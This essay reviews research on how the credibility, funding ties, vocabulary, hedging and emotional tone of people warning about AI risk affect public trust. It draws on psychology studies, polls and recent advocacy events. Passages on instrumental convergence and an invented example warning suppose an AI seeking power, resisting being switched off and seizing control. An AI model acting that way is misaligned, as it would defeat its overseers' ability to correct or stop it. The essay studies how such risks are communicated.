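Fiske and Dupree (2014) argue in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* that people judge others first on warmth (whether they are friend or foe) and then on competence (whether they can act on their intentions). They asked American adults online how society sees various jobs. The responses suggested that society respects scientists and researchers but finds them cold, along with engineers, lawyers, accountants and chief executives. Teachers and nurses scored best for warmth, according to ZME Science (2014). Most of the best-known people who warn about AI are scientists, engineers or chief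 executives.

A second group said that few people distrusted climate scientists outright, but that many suspected them of wanting research money. Fiske said in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative* that people believe scientists have the knowledge, but "our intentions are not necessarily trusted." She and Dupree advise scientists to teach and discuss rather than persuade, because the public trusts impartiality.

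Later research suggests that "warmth" is the wrong word for what scientists lack. In *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024) separated warmth (being friendly and caring) from morality (being fair and just). Each of 2,780 Americans rated four kinds of scientist. The table gives average scores out of 7 for six of the 45 kinds.

| Kind of scientist | Competence | Morality | Warmth | Trust |
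|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientist | 6.39 | 5.67 | 4.72 | 5.53 |
| Zoologist | 6.00 | 5.93 | 6.09 | 5.48 |
| Computer scientist | 6.26 | 5.24 | 4.08 | 5.05 |
| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 |
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 4.28 |

Of the 45 kinds of scientist in the study, Americans saw only economists as colder than computer scientists. Yet they trusted computer scientists slightly more than psychologists, whom they saw as far warmer. Across the study, perceived morality predicted trust more than twice as strongly as perceived competence and about five times as strongly as perceived warmth. The study was correlational, so some participants may have called a scientist fair because they already trusted that kind of scientist.

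Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contested subjects, such as climatologists. AI has become much more contested since 2024. A computer scientist who warns about it today may therefore depend more on seeming fair than these ratings suggest, and would probably gain little from being friendlier on television.

People also judge scientists by their employers. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, participants thought a university scientist was more moral than the typical scientist and a pharmaceutical company's scientist was less moral. Walter and colleagues found a further disadvantage for AI scientists, whom Americans rate well below other scientists on shared values. Coldness alone is unlikely to explain that gap, because Americans find most scientists a little cold.

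### How the AI safety community looks from outside

Doubts about a community insider's intentions extend to the group and its donors. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that effective altruism supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research, and that many leading figures still speak at its conferences and share its donors. Effective altruism's reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

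Much of the remaining money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that their foundation provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. An outsider may reasonably ask whether a researcher who depends on that foundation could conclude that the danger is small without risking their funding.

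The usual defence is that hardly anyone else would fund this work when it began. A donor who funds research on a neglected problem will inevitably have funded most of it. Moskovitz's main adviser on giving, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also published its grants, which made the ties easy to trace.

Open Philanthropy's funding became a political story in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention to remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias, and would favour licensing rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its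 main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic.

But outside groups had paid for congressional fellows for decades, and few legislators' offices could afford their own AI expert. That December, Politico itself reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. The objection to hidden influence applies to these fellows too, as does the reply that a well-informed adviser is better than none.

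The community's preference for working out of public view made suspicion worse. Transformer explains that early AI safety researchers avoided publicity because they thought it might start a race to build the technology they feared. They had some reason to think so, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized their concerns, partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

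But people who work quietly with legislators and rich donors can seem to want power for themselves. About two years before the article, a survey asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the community was making, and insularity was one of their main complaints. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that for an outsider "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when they lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asked what people would think if campaigners against climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

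It is less clear whether the wider public holds speakers' ties to effective altruism against them. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Akshyae Singh, who runs a training programme for people who make online content about AI safety, says the usual reaction elsewhere is "Who are you guys?" If Singh is right, these ties reduce a speaker's credibility mainly with politicians, journalists and technology executives, who have heard of effective altruism.

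### The argument over ordinary people

In March 2026, protesters marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer reported between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Its article argues that such a small and uniform movement can't put enough pressure on governments or companies, and that it should ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

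Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, compares those worries to symptoms. He thinks the underlying cause is a small set of unaccountable billionaires, who could also lead to a catastrophe. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. He says his main concern is existential risk, but campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

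Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its experts' high credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. He also expects that a movement that took up every grievance about AI would drop extinction risk first. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic offers some support for this, since existential risk ranked last among people's AI concerns in every demographic group. The publication Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from the same poll, arguing that a cause ranked so low needs allies to get any attention.

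Sherman's career shows one risk of recruiting outsiders. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Sounding like an ordinary angry citizen may make a speaker more relatable than a researcher, but also harder to vouch for.

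McCoy and Leicht's argument is mainly about political power. A coalition could win votes in Congress even if nobody found its speakers more believable than Bengio. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether a familiar speaker makes a warning more believable on other topics.

### Experiments that match the speaker to the audience

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied how about 1,500 Americans reacted to a debate on vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. They first measured participants' values. People who favoured traditional authority and self-reliance tended to think the vaccine riskier than people who favoured equality and collective responsibility did.

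Some participants then read arguments for and against compulsory vaccination from invented experts, all men. The researchers used photographs and book titles to suggest each expert's values. One might have grey hair and a suit, and another a beard and a denim shirt. When the traditional-looking expert argued against compulsory vaccination and the egalitarian-looking one argued for it, the two groups of participants disagreed more. When the experts swapped arguments, the disagreement largely disappeared.

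Participants needed to know only the experts' faces and a few titles. But the experts who closed the gap both seemed to share the listener's values and said something that people with those values don't usually say. The unexpected message may have helped as much as the apparent similarity in values.

In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found a similar pattern in party politics when they randomly varied which party's politicians corrected doubts about climate change. Corrections from Republicans were the most likely to persuade people that scientists agree humans are warming the planet, though the size of the effect depended on the listener's own party. Benegal and Scruggs attribute the result to Republicans speaking against their partisan interest. That would explain why similarity alone isn't enough, because a Democrat learns nothing new from hearing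 a fellow Democrat accept climate science.

In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) tested which traits make people prefer one scientist to another before either has said anything. In March 2020, 1,005 American adults each saw five pairs of invented scientists and chose one from each pair to advise their local government. The researchers randomly varied each scientist's sex, race, field and employer. Half the participants also saw whether the scientists were Democrats, Republicans or independents.

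The scientist's field mattered most. Participants were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely to choose a physicist, medical scientist or environmental scientist than an economist. They were 9 points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government one. Sex and race made very little difference overall, but when party labels were absent, being a woman raised a scientist's chances of being chosen by 8 points among Democrats and lowered them by 6 points among Republicans.

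On average, participants preferred scientists with no party affiliation. Democrats liked independents about as much as fellow Democrats, while Republicans favoured only Republicans. Democrats also preferred university scientists, whereas Republicans preferred those in industry. If that carried over to AI, a professor such as Bengio would have an advantage with Democrats, and a company researcher such as Evan Hubinger might do better with Republicans. However, participants were choosing an adviser for their own district, and party loyalty may matter more in filling a political job than in judging a warning.

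Party mattered less when participants rated how qualified the scientists were. Participants thought industry scientists were less likely to care about the public interest, though not clearly less qualified. So a company employee who warns about AI will probably find it easier to convince people that he knows the subject than that he cares about the public interest.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same programme

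In mid-September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Common Dreams reported that Sanders blamed Congress under both parties for neglecting the issue and complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made almost all the decisions about AI. He described the danger in terms of democracy and wealth, which his supporters already care about.

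Bannon had joined a similar coalition a year earlier. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories were so varied that almost any American could find some they liked and some they disliked. They included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser.

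Sanders and Bannon disagree about so much that a shared ideology can't easily explain their warnings. But they do share one relevant attitude, hostility to technology billionaires. Neither has technical knowledge to add. In February, Sanders visited MIRI's offices in Berkeley to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For someone who already knows MIRI's argument, Sanders's version is not a second piece of evidence, even if millions of people find it more persuasive coming from him.

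Benegal and Scruggs's result suggests that Bannon's warning should carry more weight with Republicans than Sanders's, particularly since Trump has called the alarm a hoax. But the comparison with climate change is imperfect, because Bannon has attacked technology companies for years and his supporters won't be surprised when he does it again. Most of Trump's voters in the Public First poll also saw at least a moderate risk. Bannon may be repeating what much of his audience believes, in which case people trust him on AI because they agree with him.

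Bannon's presence at a forum with Sanders might still slow political polarization over AI risk, even if it changes no one's mind in the room. In Kahan and colleagues' study, participants split further when the expert on each side of the debate looked like the kind of person who would take that side. If Sanders and other left-wing politicians became the only prominent people calling for a pause, conservatives might start to see concern about AI as a left-wing attitude. YouGov's polls already show a divide opening.

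### Clergy, unions and parents

Religious leaders can easily claim to share their followers' values. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. The same month, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter urging Trump to lead on AI without letting it get out of control. Churchgoers who have never heard of MIRI may take a warning seriously if it comes from someone they already ask for advice on how to live.

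A trusted speaker can lose trust by taking what listeners see as the other side's position. In 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, a long appeal to protect the environment. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) compared American opinion before and after. Some people may have become more concerned about climate change, but conservatives, including conservative Catholics, kept their existing view and thought the Pope less credible on the subject. The study compared people who had and hadn't heard of the document, so it can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment. AI also divided Americans much less in 2025 than climate change did in 2015, which gives religious leaders a better chance of being heard if they speak before opinions become fixed.

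Unions speak for people with a direct stake in how AI affects work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how film and television studios may use AI to write scripts. A union's stake gives listeners a reason to discount what it says about job losses, as they would a company's forecast of its own sales. But workers may well prefer a speaker who shares their stake. Screenwriters have no special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control, so the union's credibility may not extend to that question.

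The same limit applies to bereaved parents. In September 2025 Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee about their teenage sons, who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Nobody doubted that they cared about children, and they could describe what the chatbots had written. McCoy says organisers put the people most affected first because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." But Sherman's side roads work only if listeners who believe Garcia about chatbots also believe warnings about superintelligence, and most could accept one without the other.

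### Finding out whom people trust

One proposal for AI safety is to copy Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies how to talk about climate change. Its Britain Talks Climate project surveyed more than 10,000 people and sorted the British public into seven groups by their core values. The charity works out what concerns each group and whom it trusts, shares the results for free and trains people to use them. An AI version could ask the same seven groups about AI, test different messages and speakers on each, and train doctors, clergy and other professionals to talk to people who wouldn't seek out a lecture on superintelligence.

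Environmental researchers give similar advice. *Finding common ground*, a study of mistrust in science around the Great Barrier Reef, lists relatable "trusted messengers" and common values among ways to build trust. Even people who favour using this approach to warn about AI risk expect it to shift opinion only modestly, perhaps by a few percentage points in the groups it targets.

Doctors who explain global warming also have the advantage of passing on what nearly all climate scientists think, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. A doctor who vouches for one side of the AI dispute risks her patients' trust on a question she can't judge. And if Moskovitz's foundation paid for her training, a newspaper could write about family doctors the way the press wrote about the Washington fellows. Training from a neutral body with several kinds of funder would reduce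 that danger.

Some people in the community think the main problem is that most of its speakers are "nerdy white men", which leads other people to conclude that nobody like them is worried. Researchers who have surveyed Americans about AI replied that their results suggest otherwise. Women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of regulation and of a pause, whereas one would expect them to be less concerned if male speakers were putting them off. In the Seismic research that Transformer cites, women were more than twice as concerned as men.

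The reply is good evidence that male speakers have not prevented women from worrying. It doesn't rule out a smaller messenger effect. Women might have other reasons to worry, such as deepfakes or the threat to office jobs, and might worry even more if they heard the case from women. The survey researchers acknowledged this and suggested an experiment. Sonmez and colleagues' results are a reason to analyze each party separately in such an experiment, because replacing male scientists with female ones could raise trust among Democrats and lower it among Republicans, leaving the average almost unchanged.

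## Technical vocabulary, hedges and probabilities of catastrophe

A pastor or family doctor who agreed to warn people about AI would have to learn the AI safety community's vocabulary, then decide how much of it to repeat. Insiders face the same choice in interviews. Terms such as "misalignment" save time among colleagues, but experiments on other topics suggest that people who struggle with a text become harder to persuade.

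### How jargon affects a reader

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". People draw conclusions from how easy or hard something feels to read. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true.

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested whether difficult words cause similar trouble. They asked 650 American adults to read three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, each explaining how the technology worked and what its risks were. Some participants read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and others read versions with simpler synonyms. Half of the participants could also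 hover over any underlined term to see its definition.

Readers of the jargon version rated its ease of reading at 4.57 on a seven-point scale, and readers of the plain version rated theirs at 5.27. The definitions made no detectable difference to these ratings. Bullock and colleagues think readers blame their discomfort on the subject instead of the wording, and then look for reasons to reject the text. In their results, people who found the text harder to read also resisted it more, agreeing more often that it was not credible or that it was pressuring them.

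The same research group also found, in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020), that jargon affected how far readers identified with the science community, which in turn affected their interest in science and how well they thought they understood it. A reader who meets many unknown words may conclude that the text is for somebody else. Hillary Shulman said in Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, "Too many people think that if they just define their terms, everything is set." She has also found that people who read about immigration policy in colloquial language reported more interest in politics and more confidence in their own opinions, according to Social Science Space's *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020).

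The case against providing definitions is weaker than Shulman's remark suggests. Both papers had 650 participants and were written by the same four researchers, so they probably describe a single experiment. Readers had to use the mouse to see a definition, and some may never have done so. Those who had definitions available were also slightly more supportive of the technologies. A speaker who explains a word in passing, before the listener feels lost, might do better.

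It is also unclear how these results apply to warnings. Participants who found the text difficult and resisted it tended to see the technologies as more dangerous, which is what someone who warns about AI wants. But they were resisting a description of a new technology, and readers of a warning may resist the warning itself. Unfamiliar words could make AI sound more frightening and also make the speaker easier to dismiss, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

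The effect of jargon may also depend on how urgent the topic is. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) compared jargon about COVID-19, during the pandemic, with jargon about less urgent topics. Jargon made the less urgent texts harder to read and easier to resist, but not the COVID-19 text. People who think their lives are at stake may be willing to work through difficult language. Few Americans ranked AI among their top political issues before the autumn of 2026, so most probably had less motivation to work through jargon about it.

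### When jargon impresses

Jargon can also make a bad explanation seem better. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. One circular answer was that crushing candy can result in visible light. When the researchers added mentions of colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves", participants found the answer more satisfying, although it still explained almost nothing.

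Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers had made up the terms. Adding jargon to a complete explanation had no clear effect on satisfaction, and replacing its plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it.

"Advanced AI will seek power because of instrumental convergence" is nearly circular, since instrumental convergence is roughly the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power. A listener may approve of the explanation without learning why anyone believes the claim. But study participants became less satisfied with circular jargon after they had to answer a follow-up question or write an explanation themselves, and an interviewer who asks "How, exactly?" could have the same effect on an audience.

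Speakers may worry that plain words will make them look less expert, and in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments jargon did make the source seem more knowledgeable. But Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks found in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) that avoiding jargon made an author seem more honest and better intentioned. Americans already think AI scientists are competent and are less sure that they are trustworthy, so an AI researcher can probably risk seeming somewhat less expert.

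### How few experts know the vocabulary

Much of the community's vocabulary is unfamiliar even to people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how well they knew four terms. All had published on machine learning, worked in it or studied it at graduate level, and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

| Term | Rough meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
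|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever the main goal | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

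Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The survey had a response rate of only about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Even in their own field, 41% of the experts had at most heard of "Markov random fields", a term Field took from Stanford's machine learning courses.

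Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many experts must therefore have accepted an idea very close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term, which is a good reason to describe the idea without naming it.

People who knew the terms better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and so would learn the vocabulary. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, and none clearly changed their views. Only 87 people completed that part, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

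### One warning in two vocabularies

Here is an invented warning in the language that community insiders use with one another:

> My p(doom) is around 20%. Most of the x-risk comes from misalignment. If we get a fast takeoff before we solve scalable oversight, instrumental convergence makes takeover the default outcome.

"P(doom)" is community slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In plain words, the speaker might say:

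> I think there is about a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from us. I mainly worry that we will build a machine with goals we never meant to give it. AI could go from matching people to far surpassing them within months, before we know how to check the work of something cleverer than we are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and when nobody can switch you off. So I expect such a machine to seize control unless we find a way to prevent it.

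| Community term | Reason for the change | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | "Doom" sounds like a joke or a film | None, because the speaker now has to say which outcomes count |
| x-risk | Outsiders don't know what the "x" stands for | The term also covers other permanent catastrophes, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power for ever |
| Misalignment | It sounds like a problem with car wheels | Researchers separate goals that people specified badly from goals that training produced by accident, and "goals" may suggest human desires |
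| Fast takeoff | Listeners may think of aircraft or a business boom | Insiders disagree about the speed, and "within months" picks one answer |
| Scalable oversight | Each word is familiar, but the phrase isn't | The term includes ways to train and control AI as well as ways to check its work |
| Instrumental convergence | The name gives no hint of the reason | Researchers debate which systems and goals the argument applies to |
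| Takeover as the default outcome | "Default" can mean the likeliest outcome or the outcome if nobody acts | The plain version keeps only the second meaning |

The plain version is more than three times as long, which is a drawback in a television interview. It also invites objections. A listener who hears that nobody could switch the machine off may ask why anyone would build it that way, and 35% of Field's experts agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Outsiders would mostly miss that dispute in the first version. With the plain version, the speaker will have to answer the question, but listeners can see what they are disagreeing with.

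### Admitting what the evidence can't show

Listeners who understand a warning still have to judge how sure the speaker is. Scientists often fear that they will lose authority if they admit doubt. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, noted that news reports routinely leave out the limits of research, and that nobody knew how this affected audiences.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review by Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), describes an experiment that Jensen published in 2008. College students read a news article about cancer research that mentioned either many limitations or very few. In some versions the scientist who had done the research stated the limitations, and in others an outside scientist did. When the researcher admitted them, students thought both the researcher and the journalist were more trustworthy, and they didn't think the researcher was any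 less expert.

A later replication, which recruited participants in shopping malls, was less encouraging. When the scientist responsible for the research hedged, participants found journalists more credible, but the scientist's credibility didn't change. Students may value caveats more than shoppers do, because their lecturers teach them to look for them.

A hedge can also go too far. In a German study that Gretton and Mastroianni cite, a scientist estimated how many people had long COVID and then said that the result was "of limited significance". Participants trusted him less than a scientist who didn't hedge, perhaps because they wondered why he had mentioned the figure at all. The wording of a hedge can matter too. In another study, "may" did a speaker no harm, but "sort of" gave a worse impression to people with weaker scientific reasoning.

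Audiences react worse when experts contradict one another. Gretton and Mastroianni report that people who read conflicting findings about red meat and cancer lost trust in scientists. People who warn about AI can control how they hedge, but they can't control whether other experts disagree with them. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, will keep disagreeing whatever either of them says about the limits of the evidence.

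### Numerical ranges and vague words

A speaker can express doubt as a range of numbers or in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000. Some participants also read that the true number was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

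| What accompanied the figure | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically clear effect on either kind of trust, but the vague statement lowered both. Across the first four experiments, vague statements slightly reduced trust in the source, and ranges made almost no difference. In the fifth, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment, and giving a range did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The results also held for immigration, a divisive subject in Britain, and participants' existing opinions did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

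The comparison slightly favored the range, because "somewhat higher or lower" conveys less information. Readers who trusted the phrase less may have noticed that they had learned less from it. But many warnings about AI are just as vague. For example, "a real risk" of catastrophe could mean almost any probability.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a post by a research group within the AI safety community, states the lesson as "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair summary for unemployment and tiger numbers, where a range shows how far a count may be off. A range around the probability that AI will kill everyone can't show this, because nobody can count the futures in which that happens.

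Forecasts about other subjects are a better guide. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, found that ranges did little damage to trust even when the figures were predictions about COVID-19. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted climate scientists more when a prediction about sea levels came with both a best case and a worst case. Giving only the worst case did not increase trust, and the benefit of giving both vanished when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

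Warnings about AI are often unhelpful. Some speakers describe only the worst case, and the honest ones admit that nobody can calculate its probability. A warning might be more helpful if it also described, just as concretely, how things could go well. Expert estimates won't settle the probability, because they vary too widely. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of catastrophe at 99%, whereas Yann LeCun puts it below 1%.

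### What a stated probability of catastrophe conveys

Several famous speakers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk said at a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that".

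These figures describe different events, so they aren't directly comparable. Hinton estimated the chance of extinction within a fixed period. Amodei gave no period, and his 2023 estimate was of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which could happen without everyone dying. It covered people misusing AI and countries fighting over it, as well as AI that escapes control.

A single probability also doesn't show the estimates behind it. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being possible this century and an 80% chance of causing catastrophe if someone builds it. Another is certain it will be built this century but puts the chance of catastrophe at 24%. If people build whatever is possible, both researchers have a p(doom) of 24%. Yet the first has a much stronger reason to support a ban on the technology, while the second may think careful engineering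 is enough.

Hinton's and Musk's estimates aren't independent. In June 2024 Hinton explained that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted 10% to 20% to allow for people he knew who thought the danger was smaller. Musk was agreeing with Hinton when he gave the same range, so a listener who hears it from both men has heard little more than Hinton's estimate, adjusted for his acquaintances' opinions.

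Still, a number can sound candid. A speaker who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% admits that it probably won't happen, and someone who only wanted to frighten people might avoid admitting that. The figure is also definite enough for others to challenge. To a listener used to weather forecasts or insurance, 20% is a normal way to say "I don't know, but this is worth worrying about".

Another listener will ask where the number came from and won't be reassured by "or something like that." A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a fifth of such days. Nobody can check p(doom) this way, because there is only one future and nobody would survive to confirm the worst outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues objected on similar grounds to surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities. A forecast with a date allows an earlier check, but the forecaster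 risks being publicly wrong.

The reaction a speaker gets may depend on the audience. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026), an American experiment with articles about brain imaging, suggests that trust may depend on whether scientists express about as much uncertainty as knowledgeable readers will tolerate. The speaker matters too. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which someone explained the risk of side effects from an acne medicine. Giving a range instead of a single figure made the speaker less credible, though a narrow range reduced the credibility of a pharmaceutical company but not of a local clinician. If the same is true of warnings about AI, Hinton's range of 10% to 20% may hurt his credibility less than Amodei's range of 10% to 25% hurts his, because Amodei runs a company.

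No experiment appears to have tested how a stated p(doom) affects a speaker's credibility. In a fairly close 2018 study, the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked people to predict events such as sports results with an adviser's help. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not mind numerical probabilities and often preferred advisers who gave them to advisers who claimed certainty. This finding may not apply to p(doom), because sports fans are used to bookmakers setting odds every week and soon see who was right.

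A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could give all participants the same warning from Hinton except for one sentence, in which he calls extinction "a serious possibility", gives it a 15% chance, or gives it a 10% to 20% chance. Some participants could also read how he arrived at the figure. The researchers should ask separately whether he seems honest and whether he seems knowledgeable, because someone can believe he is sincere about a number and still think he has no basis for it.

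## Emotional tone and perceived authenticity

A scientist who warns that AI may kill everyone can sound terrified, furious or calm. The tone may affect both how seriously listeners take the danger and what they think of the speaker. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, so a tone found to persuade people to act might still make them trust the speaker less.

### What frightening messages do

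In communication research, a "fear appeal" is a message that tries to scare people into taking its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. In a typical experiment, some participants saw a frightening message about a danger such as breast cancer, while others saw a milder message or none. The experimenters then compared how closely each group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour matched the advice.

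They report the difference as d, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. The last column of the table gives the equivalent chance that a random person from the first group scores higher than a random person from the second, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the message made no difference, that chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | d | Chance of a higher score |
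|---|---|---|
| Frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.29 | 58% |
| The same, when the message said that the advice works or that people can follow it | 0.43 | 62% |
| The same, when the message said neither | 0.21 | 56% |
| The same, when the advice was to do something once | 0.43 | 62% |
| The same, when the advice was to keep doing something | 0.21 | 56% |
| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | 49% |

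Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a modest effect, and they found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Once a message was moderately frightening, adding more fear didn't help, though that comparison rests on only 21 samples with very mixed results. If this finding holds for AI warnings, a speaker who has already said that everyone could die gains little by describing how it would happen.

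Offering a remedy made more difference. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished between telling people that the recommended action works and telling them that they are able to do it. Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included the assurance that the action works (d = 0.35) as when they didn't (d = 0.18). Telling people they were able to do it made no detectable difference. The two reviews share many of the same experiments, so their findings are only partly independent.

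Some psychologists think frightening people without offering a remedy achieves nothing, because frightened people protect themselves by dismissing the message. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and then measured behaviour. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective remedy that they could use. The reviews disagree about whether fear alone has a small effect or none, but they agree that fear works better with a remedy.

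People who warn about AI have trouble offering a quick, effective remedy. A tetanus vaccination takes a few minutes and works, but stopping a dangerous AI system might take a treaty between rival governments. The Minnesota truck driver who told a reporter that there was nothing he could do was largely right. The British campaign group ControlAI has worked with creators on YouTube videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The research favours quick remedies that people need to use only once, and the title promises one, but viewers still have to believe that it would help.

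It is also unclear how well these results apply to AI, since 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Frightening messages about cancer had a large effect (0.55), while those about the environment or society had almost none (0.06). AI risk resembles climate change more than cancer, because one person's choices barely affect the danger. But only 11 comparisons were about the environment or society, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between topics.

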